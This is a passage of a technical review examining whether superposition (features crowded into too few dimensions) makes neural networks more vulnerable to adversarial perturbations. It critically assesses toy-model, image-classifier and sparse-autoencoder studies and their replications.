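The two scores tie at a distance equal to the current gap between them divided by the length of Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). The distance to error is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes. Stevinson and colleagues add that a push towards one class may enter another class's region first. With eight arrows, for example, a push from the first towards the third crosses the region of the second.

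Elhage and colleagues used a related formula in 2022 for networks that reconstruct their inputs. Their best attack on feature i is proportional to row i of WᵀW, where W is again the matrix of directions. This row lists feature i's overlap with every feature, including itself. Superposition adds many small entries to a row that would otherwise have only one non-zero entry, and each of these small entries gives an attacker another way to change the reading. When a network reads and writes along the same directions, the perturbation in Proposition 1 is the difference between two such rows.

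In the triangle, an attacker can raise a single reading by √1.5 ≈ 1.22 per unit of perturbation, compared with 1 in a network without crowding. This makes the reconstruction worse, but the distance at which the classification changes stays at 0.707a. Crowding could therefore increase the measured reconstruction error without changing the robustness curve.

### What the derivation leaves out

The formula assumes a single active feature, but real inputs usually have more. Take the four-arrow network and the input (1, 0, 0.6, 0). The third feature's arrow points opposite the first's, so it lowers the first reading to 0.4, and the distance to error drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Without crowding, the distance for this input would be 0.28. If the second input is also raised to 0.5, the readings for features 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.5, and the network gives the wrong answer with no perturbation. With several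 active features, crowding can therefore make the accuracy curve start lower as well as fall sooner. When features seldom appear together, most ordinary inputs stay close to the one-feature case, but an attacker can use inputs that don't.

The derivation also leaves out the bias and the ReLU, which help Elhage and colleagues' networks reconstruct their inputs but do much less for a network that returns the largest reading. If the bias is the same for every feature, it lowers all the readings equally, so their order and the distance to error stay the same as long as the largest reading remains above zero. If a feature is so weak that the bias cancels it, every reading becomes zero and the network can't give an answer. Unequal biases would move the boundaries closer to some features and further from others. Stevinson and colleagues trained a version with a ReLU and biases, and attacks on it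 still closely followed the direction in Proposition 1.

Training may also spread the directions unevenly. Stevinson and colleagues compare two arrangements of three features in the plane. In both, feature 1 points right and feature 2 points up. Feature 3 points diagonally up and right in the first arrangement, and diagonally down and right in the second. In the first, feature 3 doesn't help an attacker bring feature 2 level with feature 1, because it leaks equally into both. In the second, it leaks into them with opposite signs, and the perturbation needed falls from 0.707a to 0.5a.

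In either arrangement, feature 3 is only 45 degrees from feature 1, and when feature 1 is active the nearest error is 0.36a away. In the evenly spaced triangle, every error is at least 0.707a away. All three networks have 1.5 features per dimension, so that number alone can't determine the robustness curve.

The derivation's largest omission is depth. It gives every feature its own input, so the attacker can change any combination of features with a perturbation of known size. In an image classifier, the attacker changes pixels, and many layers turn those pixels into features. The layers may make some combinations hard to reach. If every pixel change that strengthens "whiskers" also strengthens "fur", the attacker can't raise one and lower the other. The layers may also magnify a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features, which would cause errors at a smaller ε than the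 formula predicts. Each layer can also have its own crowding, and later layers may filter out interference or add to it. We therefore can't use the number of features and dimensions in one layer to predict the ε at which a deep network's accuracy will fall.

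## What happens in small trained models when crowding is varied?

Researchers study crowding by training small networks on synthetic data. They choose the features in the data, so they can count how many each network has learned. The more crowded networks were generally easier to attack. But the main results use a single perturbation size, so they give only one point on each network's robustness curve rather than the whole curve.

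### Sparsity as the control

The standard design comes from Elhage and colleagues. Their network takes n numbers, each the strength of one feature, squeezes them into m hidden values and tries to reconstruct the original n:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The same matrix W maps the features into the hidden space and back out, and b is the bias. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

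The experimenter controls the amount of superposition indirectly, by changing the sparsity S. Learning another feature lowers the error when that feature appears. Once all m dimensions are in use, it also adds interference, which raises the error on other features. At high sparsity, interference adds little error, as in the pentagon network, so the network learns more features. Without the ReLU, learning more than m features never lowers the total error, however sparse the data is.

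In a network with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the number of features per dimension rose unevenly with sparsity, with plateaus at 1 and 2. At 2, the features formed pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, and each pair shared one dimension.

Elhage and colleagues measured vulnerability to perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 10% of the average input's norm. Gradient descent worked poorly as an attack on extremely sparse data, because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time and so had no gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each output feature and used the most damaging one. Under this attack, vulnerability rose more than threefold and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

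Algebra explains much of this match. A change δ in the input changes the readings, before the bias and the ReLU, by WᵀWδ. The matrix WᵀW scales changes along m perpendicular directions and removes any part of a change perpendicular to them all. The m scaling factors add up to ‖W‖², the sum of the squared entries of W, so their average is ‖W‖²/m, which is the measure of features per dimension. The best-aimed attack is scaled by the largest factor, which is at least the average. With four features per dimension, some perturbation therefore shifts the readings by at least four times its length. So we should expect vulnerability to rise with this measure. The experiment shows that the bias and the ReLU, which filter out interference on ordinary inputs, don't cancel the effect.

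### Thirty networks and an unexpected dip

Gorton and Lewis used the same design with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained 30 networks, from one where every feature was always active to one where each was active 10% of the time. The perturbation size was again 10% of the average input norm. (Their formula for features per dimension divides ‖W‖² by n, which elsewhere in the paper is the number of features. The right divisor is the number of hidden dimensions, 20.)

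Across the networks, vulnerability to the calculated attack from 2022 had a correlation of about 0.99 with features per dimension. But that attack targets one output feature, so it may not do the most damage to the whole reconstruction. For their main results, Gorton and Lewis therefore added a little noise to each input to get around the missing gradients, then took one gradient step of the allowed length. Vulnerability again rose with features per dimension, except for one striking dip where the features form opposite pairs.

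Superposition began when each feature was active about 59% of the time, and the networks moved beyond opposite pairs at about 25%. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but a short calculation suggests a possible reason. The two readings in an opposite pair are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so if we ignore the bias, the ReLU always sets one of them to zero. An attacker who lowers one input and raises the other, with a total L2 length of ε, moves each reading by √2·ε. The combined shift is 2ε, as we'd expect with two features per dimension, but the ReLU passes only one of the readings, so the output moves by 1.41ε. In a less regular network with 1.7 features per dimension, the output can move by 1.7ε or more if all the readings are above zero. Switching from that arrangement to opposite pairs would therefore make the network less vulnerable even though it adds features.

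### Training the networks to resist attacks

If crowding makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks might make them less crowded. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly, with attacks on one random feature at a time. Superposition fell, but eliminating it required attacks as large as 80% of the input's norm, which they considered unreasonable.

Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained a second set of networks over the same range of sparsity. Half of the training loss came from ordinary inputs and half from attacked ones, with each attack's size set to 10% of the input's norm. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In a pair of networks that they compare in detail, average interference was about half as large in the robust one.

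Part of that halving probably comes from the networks learning fewer features, because a dropped feature can't interfere with the others. But the robust networks were often more robust than you'd expect from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others, which fits the three-feature examples, where equally crowded networks had different distances to error.

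Gorton and Lewis take these results as evidence that robustness and superposition control each other. The experiment shows that adversarial training lowers crowding in this kind of network. It can't show how much of the extra robustness comes from the lower crowding, because the same training also changes the biases and how the features are arranged. The reduction also doesn't always carry over to larger networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that as a classifier's capacity grows, the effect of adversarial training shifts from removing features towards adding them.

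### Which features does adversarial training drop?

In August 2026, Elimadi looked at which features the adversarially trained networks had stopped representing. The networks again had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its column in W was shorter than 0.01, which is a strict test because a fully learned feature's column has a length of about 1. Adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training at all four sparsity levels in the study, 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. Elimadi chose those levels because the difference appears there. Both kinds of training drop most features at 0.7 and below and keep them all at 0.98 and above.

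In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 70 features by 0.2 to make them fragile and the other 30 by 6. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. The ordinarily trained network dropped none at sparsity levels of 0.88 and 0.90. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, like those that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

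The result is clean, but the set-up makes it hard to avoid. The attack budget, 10% of the average input norm, is about 0.9 at the highest sparsity and larger at the others. A weak feature can't exceed 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake one with a fraction of the budget, while an active strong feature is always above 4.6. The experiment shows that networks drop features much smaller than the attack. It doesn't show what happens when features have similar strength and crowding itself would have to determine the outcome. The toy network also has no labels, so "non-robust" here just means weak, which Elimadi partly acknowledges by calling the set-up an approximation.

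Elimadi also added up each feature's overlaps with all the others and found that the totals for the kept features clustered near −1. These totals are consistent with opposite pairs, which is how Elimadi interprets them, since a feature with a single opposite partner has a total of exactly −1. But they don't rule out other arrangements, because each feature's overlaps with the rest add up to −1 whenever the directions all have length one and sum to zero. For example, the total is −½ − ½ = −1 in the triangle and 2 × 0.31 − 2 × 0.81 ≈ −1 in the pentagon.

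### A classifier with a known right answer

Stevinson and colleagues replaced reconstruction with classification. The input contains one or more numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. Most of the numbers are zero, and the rest are random values between 0 and 1. The network is the one in Proposition 1, with m hidden values and a score for each class. Because the rule is simple, the researchers can recompute the correct class after each attack and exclude any attack that changes it.

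They first tested whether PGD finds the attack that their formula predicts. They ran L2 attacks at ε = 0.2 on five trained networks of each size and measured the cosine similarity between each successful perturbation and the predicted one. A similarity of 1 means the two perturbations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Classes | Hidden dimensions | PGD and prediction | Random direction and prediction |
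|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

With a ReLU and biases on the outputs, the similarities for 30 and 90 classes were again 0.96 and 0.92. Stevinson and colleagues also tried attacks that don't use the network's gradients. For 90 classes at ε = 0.1, the similarity was 0.79 for a method that estimates gradients from small changes in the input and 0.55 for Square Attack, which searches at random.

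These similarities are weaker evidence about crowding than they look. The main network is linear from input to scores, so the formula gives the direction in which one class's score gains fastest on another's, and a competent gradient attack ought to find that direction with or without superposition. Random directions are also too easy a comparison, because most of them don't cause an error. Any perturbation that does cause one has to move towards a boundary, so it will partly agree with the prediction.

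Without crowding, when there were as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attack attempts and none succeeded at any ε they tried. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. This result is expected from the geometry when every class has its own direction at right angles to the rest. In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others while the rest remained crowded. Attacks between the crowded classes then did not change that class's inputs.

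They also measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 while adding classes to fixed-width networks. The last two columns come from an independent team that repeated the experiment in summer 2026.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 92.0% | 100% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 70.5% |
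| 3 | 31.0% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 33.5% | 18.7% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls in every column as classes are added. This is the most direct evidence from toy models for the claim about robustness curves, because it measures accuracy and uses the same ε throughout. The formula for features around a circle gives a rough check on the two-dimensional results. For one active input with strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it predicts robust accuracies of 60%, 31% and 0% for four, six and eight classes. The measured values are mostly higher, possibly because an attack on a weak input can overshoot and change the correct class too, and so not count as a success.

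The original figure of 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions is harder to reconcile with the other results. Stevinson and colleagues report that their networks exceed 95% accuracy before any attack, and that attacks never succeed when there are as many dimensions as classes. If both are true, this figure should be above 95%. Perhaps this network trained less well, but we can't check because the table doesn't include clean accuracy.

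If the two-dimensional networks all started above 95% accuracy, the six-class network lost at least 64 percentage points between ε = 0 and ε = 0.2, while the four-class network lost at most 24. Accuracy therefore fell faster on average over that range with more crowding, but results at a single ε can't show whether it fell steadily or all at once.

### What the replication changed

The independent team reproduced the main findings, and their attacks matched the predicted direction even more closely than the original attacks did, with a similarity of 1.00 for all three sizes. They attribute the difference to running PGD until it reached the best perturbation it could find, whereas the original stopped as soon as the answer changed.

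For a fairer comparison with random directions, they also kept only the random perturbations that caused an error. The similarity of these perturbations to the prediction was 0.64 for six classes, 0.43 for 30 and 0.21 for 90. PGD still agrees far better, but the baseline should be those values rather than zero. When they aimed attacks at chosen classes, the perturbations matched the formula even in networks with no crowding, where the attacks failed to cause errors, so a match alone isn't a sign of superposition.

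The replication's robust accuracies differ from the original's by up to 19 points. In two dimensions, the replication's networks were more robust at every level of crowding, which the team attributes to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. The stopping rule may also have contributed, since an attack that keeps running is more likely to overshoot and change the correct class.

For five dimensions, robust accuracy was lower in the replication than in the original paper as soon as there were more classes than dimensions. The team attributes this to a stronger attack, with random starting points, bigger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes those settings, but the team found them missing from the released code. When they ran that code unchanged, robust accuracy rose from 95.0% with one class per dimension to 97.0% with two, so doubling the crowding seemed to do no harm.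 With the stronger attack, it fell from 97.3% to 70.5%. A weak attack can hide the effect of crowding in a toy model, and it can also make a full-sized network look more robust than it is.

The replication also weakens Stevinson and colleagues' secondary claim that a wider network is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. In their figures, this holds for two, three and four classes per dimension but not for one. In the replication, it clearly holds only for four, and at two the wider network does worse.

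### The arrangement matters as well as the number

In the same toy task, Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tend to be active together. When the inputs were independent, different training runs arranged the classes differently, and an attack made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When inputs came in linked pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to be active along with its neighbours in a fixed cycle, the runs arranged the classes almost identically and 98% transferred. Correlations between inputs can therefore determine which perturbations work, even when the number of classes per dimension doesn't change.

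The replication found the same trend in transfer, though with different magnitudes. It also found that features that were active together stayed roughly perpendicular when the network had enough dimensions, but collapsed onto a shared direction when dimensions were scarce. A classifier will struggle to tell apart two classes whose features share a direction, even though the number of classes per dimension stays the same.

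### Objections and replies

One objection to the sparsity experiments is that the most and least crowded networks received different inputs and attacks of different sizes, because changing the sparsity changes both. With 100 features that are always active, the average input norm is about 5.8, so the perturbation size is 0.58. When each feature is active 10% of the time, the norm is about 1.8 and the perturbation size is 0.18.

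Gorton and Lewis reply that the bias should run the other way. With fewer active features, more outputs sit at zero, where a small perturbation has no effect, so sparse data should make a network look more robust. They also note that the trend was the same in the adversarially trained networks, where crowding changed without a change in the data. The second reply is stronger, although adversarial training changes other things besides crowding.

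In the original table of classification results, a network with eight classes in two dimensions has a robust accuracy of 11.1%, and one with ten classes in five dimensions has 87.2%. In the replication, the figures are 18.7% and 70.5%. The data can't explain the gap, because the tasks are almost the same and the ten-class one is, if anything, harder. The comparison also helps answer another criticism, that a network with more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more to work with. Here the network with more classes is more robust. It also has more hidden dimensions and more weights, but extra dimensions are what relieve crowding in this task, so the effect of less crowding can't be fully separated from that of a larger network.

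Critics also object that in many networks, doubling all the weights in a layer would quadruple ‖W‖²/m without changing any answer. The usual reply is that this can't happen in the reconstruction network, because W both encodes and decodes the features, so doubling it would make the outputs about four times too large. That defends the measure only in these experiments. For a classifier with separate encoding and decoding weights, it is safer to count classes per dimension, as Stevinson and colleagues do.

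Reconstruction error is also a poor substitute for accuracy, as the triangle of features showed. We therefore need the results with classes, not the threefold rise in vulnerability, to estimate how many correct answers a classifier would lose.

The phrase "three times more vulnerable" depends heavily on the network used for comparison. Gorton and Lewis use the network whose features are always active as the baseline. It has 20 dimensions for 100 features, so it can't reconstruct most of the variation in its inputs, and its squared error before any attack is about 80/12 ≈ 6.7. An attack of length 0.58 adds at most 0.58² ≈ 0.33 if we keep the original input as the target. The baseline is therefore 7.0 if we count the total error under attack and 0.33 if we count only the damage from the attack. If the target moves with the input, a network with a dimension for every feature has no error under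 any attack that keeps its inputs positive, so the multiple measured against that network would be infinite. The percentages in the classification experiments don't have this problem because they don't need a baseline.

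## Does the link between crowding and robustness hold in image classifiers?

Outside toy networks, nobody has a full list of the features, so researchers measure a proxy that they hope rises and falls with crowding. They have used the directions that a network's final layer assigns to the classes, and the features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations.

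### Stand-ins for the true features

As in the toy classifiers, the final layer scores each class c with its own direction, w_c. We can read these directions from the weights, we know which class each one represents, and we can calculate every overlap exactly. But classes are only the last features that a network computes. It may crowd together features for whiskers, wheels and curved edges in earlier layers, and we can't measure that crowding from the class directions.

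A sparse autoencoder can be trained on any layer. It takes the layer's N activations, h, and computes a longer list of D numbers, z, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), h′ = W_dec z.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is that direction's strength in the current input. Training minimises the squared error between h′ and h plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. A variant called TopK keeps only the k largest entries. If the activations are sums of a few feature directions, the columns of W_dec should be close to those directions after training.

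That doesn't always happen. An autoencoder can split one feature into several, merge several into one, or miss some. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

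### A narrow layer before the classifier

Stevinson and colleagues used class directions. They trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). For STL-10 (ten classes), they used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They inserted a layer of m numbers just before the class scores, with m between one fifth of the number of classes and the full number. On CIFAR-10, this range runs from m = 2, or five classes per dimension, to m = 10, or one class per dimension. They trained five networks for each value of m.

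Many layers lie between the pixels and this narrow layer, so Proposition 1 can't give the best attack in pixels. Stevinson and colleagues tested a weaker prediction about an attack's side effects on the other classes. For each attack that turned class s into class t, they did the following:

1. For every class c, multiply the gradient of its score by the perturbation. This estimates how much the attack raises that class's score.
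2. For every class c, compute w_c · (w_t − w_s). This is how much the score would rise if the activations moved along the difference between the two class directions.
3. Correlate the two lists, leaving out s and t, because any successful attack raises t relative to s.

In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the class directions predicted. The average correlations for L∞ attacks at ε = 2/255 were:

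| Classes per dimension | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The trend also holds for larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the correlation falls from 0.78 in the narrowest layer to 0.30 in the widest.

These figures describe the structure of successful attacks. They don't measure how many attacks succeed or at what ε, so we can't infer the height or steepness of the robustness curve from them.

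Part of the trend also follows from geometry. The class scores are linear in the narrow layer's activations, so the first list is w_c · Δh, where Δh is the estimated shift that the attack causes in that layer. The second list is the same calculation with w_t − w_s in place of Δh. If m = 2 and the ten class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation over all ten classes is the cosine of the angle between Δh and w_t − w_s. If the attack raises t relative to s, this angle can't exceed 90 degrees. If every angle up to 90 degrees were equally likely, the average correlation would be 0.64, though leaving out s and t changes this somewhat. The observed 0.89 is still higher, but we should compare it with roughly 0.64 instead of zero.

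At the other end, if ten class directions are at right angles in ten dimensions, the second list is zero for every class except s and t, so the attack has no pattern to match. The correlation would fall as the layer widened even if attacks remained just as easy.

The similarity of some classes may also contribute. Networks trained from different random starting points arranged the CIFAR-10 classes in much the same way, with "cat" close to "dog", for example. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs, it reached nearly 100% accuracy. Its classes were almost equally spaced, and their order differed from run to run. The side effects of an attack may therefore partly reflect which classes are hard for a network to tell apart, as well as how little room it has for them.

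### What happened to accuracy

Narrowing the layer also lowered the CIFAR-10 transformers' accuracy on unperturbed images, from 89% with ten dimensions to 59% with two. A critic could therefore attribute the high correlations to poor training instead of crowding.

Stevinson and colleagues reply with results from ResNet-50 networks, which lose much less accuracy when a layer is narrow. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, while the correlation rose from 0.33 with the widest layer to 0.80 with the narrowest. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was about 83% at every width, and the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.38. This answers the critic well, since the pattern appears even where accuracy hardly changes. But these results, like the main ones, concern the structure of attacks.

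An appendix gives the CIFAR-10 transformers' robust accuracy at a single perturbation size, ε = 2/255 in L∞, and their accuracy on images with 15 common types of corruption, such as blur and fog. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Classes per dimension | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy | Points lost to the attack | Share of correct answers that survive it |
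|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 46 | 20% |
| 3.3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 65 | 16% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 74 | 15% |
| 1 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 75 | 15% |

The most crowded networks have the lowest robust accuracy, but only by 2.3 points. Their accuracy is also much lower at ε = 0, so they have less to lose. Between ε = 0 and 2/255, it falls by an average of 23 points per 1/255, compared with 38 points for the least crowded networks. At these two points on the curve, more crowding is associated with a slower fall, which is the opposite of the claim.

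Crowding doesn't seem to make the correct answers more fragile either. A fifth of them survive the attack in the most crowded networks, and slightly less than a sixth in the least crowded. We can't conclude much from this difference, because the images a weak classifier gets right may be the easiest ones, and by 2/255 all four curves have fallen most of the way to zero. Crowding could still affect how quickly they fall, but we would need to measure robust accuracy at smaller perturbation sizes, such as 0.25/255 and 0.5/255, to know.

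Stevinson and colleagues use the same table to argue against a different explanation, that a narrow layer makes a network weaker in every way. As the layer narrows, accuracy on corrupted images falls along with clean accuracy, while robust accuracy is low at every width. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability isn't a general result of reduced capacity. That seems right, but the consistently low robust accuracy is also hard to explain by crowding. If crowding in the final layer were the main cause of the vulnerability, widening that layer should have raised robust accuracy substantially.

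In the toy classifiers, attacks never succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes. The image classifiers with one class per dimension still get about 86% of attacked images wrong, so most of their vulnerability must come from something other than a shortage of dimensions for the classes, perhaps crowding in earlier layers or fragile patterns in the images. This is compatible with Stevinson and colleagues' claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They accept that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and that superposition may be secondary in networks with plenty of room for their features.

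### Crowding without a narrow layer

Most classifiers have no such narrow layer, and many have far more dimensions than classes. Stevinson and colleagues argue that their account can still apply, because a network may use only a few of its dimensions. They trained ordinary vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They measured the number of dimensions a network used as the smallest number of perpendicular directions that together account for 95% of the variance in its 384 activations.

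| Weight decay | Dimensions in use | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions in use and raised the correlation, much as a narrow layer does. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore make networks vulnerable by accident.

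The row with nine dimensions shows why this conclusion needs more evidence. Ten classes fit into nine dimensions as a simplex, which doesn't reduce robustness in the simple derivation. A network with that arrangement would score 9 on this measure, and its class directions would predict no side effects, because every other class would overlap equally with s and t. A correlation of 0.68 must therefore come from an uneven arrangement of the classes, even though nine dimensions have room for an even one. And since the experiment measures correlation, it doesn't show whether the networks with strong weight decay were easier to fool.

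### Autoencoders on robust networks

Gorton and Lewis studied hidden layers instead of class directions. They used published ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 attacks of size 0 (ordinary training), 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each of the four main stages, with eight times as many features as activations. They first standardised the activations so that a network with larger activations wouldn't appear harder to reconstruct.

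TopK autoencoders that could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time had consistently lower error on more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. A more crowded layer has more features to find, usually has more of them active at once, and has overlapping directions that are easier to confuse. They write that they can't think of another change in a network that would lower the autoencoder's error.

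But an autoencoder's error can also depend on how many features are active at once, even when the layer isn't crowded. Suppose two networks each have a layer with 100 dimensions and 100 features, all at right angles, but 20 equally strong features are active on each image in the first network and only five in the second. An autoencoder that has found every direction perfectly but can use only eight at a time misses 12 of the 20 active features in the first network, or 60% of the squared activation, and none in the second.

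Adversarial training might have a similar effect on real networks. It can teach a network to ignore fine detail that attackers exploit, which would leave fewer features active on each image or simplify the activations in some other way. Shi and colleagues also say that these untested alternatives limit how firmly the error can be linked to interference.

Even if the lower error does reflect less crowding, crowding may not have made the ordinary networks vulnerable. Elimadi concluded from toy networks that adversarial training discards fragile features. If it does the same in real networks, they could become more robust because they stop using those features, with lower interference as a by-product. Elimadi proposes a test with sparse autoencoders in real networks as the next step.

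Gorton and Lewis give the widths of the network's four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. A ResNet-18 ends with 512 dimensions, while a ResNet-50 ends with 2,048. Either the widths or the name of the network must be wrong, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment.

### More active features under attack

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on ordinary and attacked images, using 100,000 images for each condition. They compared PGD with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step.

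| Part of the network | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD multiplies the number of active features by 2.8. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps can exploit interference that builds up from layer to layer. This fits the results from their toy networks, where attacks activated many interfering features at once.

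FGSM makes that interpretation less certain, because it hardly changes the number of active features in the last stage. If the FGSM images also fooled the network, an attack doesn't need to activate many extra features there. PGD may push the activations further from those of any ordinary photograph. An autoencoder has no single direction for a pattern that was absent from its training data, so it may have to combine many unrelated directions to represent it. Gorton and Lewis don't state the size of the attacks, which makes the two columns harder to compare. A useful control would be to shift the activations in a random direction, by the same distance as the attack does, and count the active features again.

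A check by Stevinson and colleagues partly answers the stronger objection that an autoencoder trained on ordinary images can't be trusted on attacked ones at all. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and replaced the activations of one layer at a time with an autoencoder's reconstruction. On images that had fooled the model every time, this restored the right answer in only 1% to 2% of cases at three earlier layers and 11% at the last one. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work, but this doesn't show that the autoencoder's features are the ones CLIP uses.

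### Counting effective features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues use autoencoders in another way. They add up each feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives the feature's share, pᵢ. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 70% of the total and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons, N, gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer carries more effective features than it has neurons.

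Bereska and colleagues tested the measure, F, on 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into five neurons. F had a correlation of 0.94 with the superposition they calculated directly from the weights. They also tested how F changed as they enlarged the autoencoder. It kept growing under a weak sparsity penalty, because the autoencoder kept splitting features into finer pieces, but levelled off under a suitable one. They therefore advise comparing networks measured with the same kind of autoencoder, and not treating F as a literal number of features.

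They then trained networks against PGD attacks of different strengths. Whether the count rose or fell depended on how hard the task was and how much capacity the network had. They had reasoned that if crowding causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower the count.

Experiments on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes varied the number of classes. With two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. With ten, it reduced the number by up to 60%, especially in early layers. With three, mild adversarial training often raised the number and stronger training lowered it. Capacity had a similar effect in networks with a single hidden layer. The smallest, with eight hidden units or filters, lost effective features on every task, while the largest gained them even with ten classes.

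In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the feature count fell by up to half in the early layers and grew by up to four times in the deep ones. That growth disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its normal width. They distinguish an "abundance" regime, in which a network has capacity to spare and adds features that help it resist attacks, from a "scarcity" regime, in which it has to discard some. They admit that several patterns don't fit neatly, including two-class networks that sometimes had lower counts than three-class ones.

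Their comparisons use the strength of adversarial training rather than robust accuracy. Adversarial training normally makes a network more robust, but without robust accuracies we can't tell whether the networks that gained the most features also gained the most robustness.

### Do the two groups' results conflict?

Gorton and Lewis report that robust networks have less superposition, while Bereska and colleagues report that they can have more. These conclusions conflict, but the measurements behind them can still be compatible, because reconstruction error depends on what the autoencoder fails to capture, while the effective count depends only on the features it captures and how evenly the activation is spread among them.

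Both results can hold at once in the layer with 100 dimensions. Suppose that before adversarial training, the network uses 50 features equally often, with 20 active on each image. Afterwards, it uses all 100 equally often, with only five active on each image. The error of an autoencoder limited to eight features per image falls from 60% to zero, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition. The effective count of features rises from 50 to 100, which Bereska and colleagues would read as more. But every feature has its own dimension throughout, so there is no superposition before or after training.

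The tasks also differ. Gorton and Lewis studied networks that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used at most ten classes. A ResNet18 on ImageNet might well be in the scarcity regime, where Bereska and colleagues also expect adversarial training to remove features. Someone could test this by applying both measures to the same networks, at several widths and on tasks of different difficulty.

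If the effective count is a fair measure of crowding, the abundance regime is a serious problem for the idea that networks must give up superposition to become robust. It would also limit Elimadi's account, because a network that only discards features can't end up with more of them. But the count can rise just because a few dominant features weaken and activation spreads more evenly. The count also doesn't measure the angles between features, which determine how much an attacker can gain from interference.

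Both groups changed a network's robustness and looked at what happened to its features. Neither experiment shows how the robustness curve would change if someone changed the crowding and left the training alone. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this in a real network. The narrow layer comes closest, but it controls crowding only at the very end of the network, and robust accuracy hardly changed in that test. Bereska and colleagues propose building networks whose design limits superposition and then measuring their robustness. That would be a more direct test if the networks had similar clean accuracy.

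### Language models

Bereska and colleagues also used autoencoders to count features in Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 activations per layer. In one of its early layers, about 21,000 autoencoder features were active at least sometimes, which came to 5,600 effective features, or 11 per dimension. This is evidence that the model is crowded, but they didn't attack it, so they didn't test its robustness.

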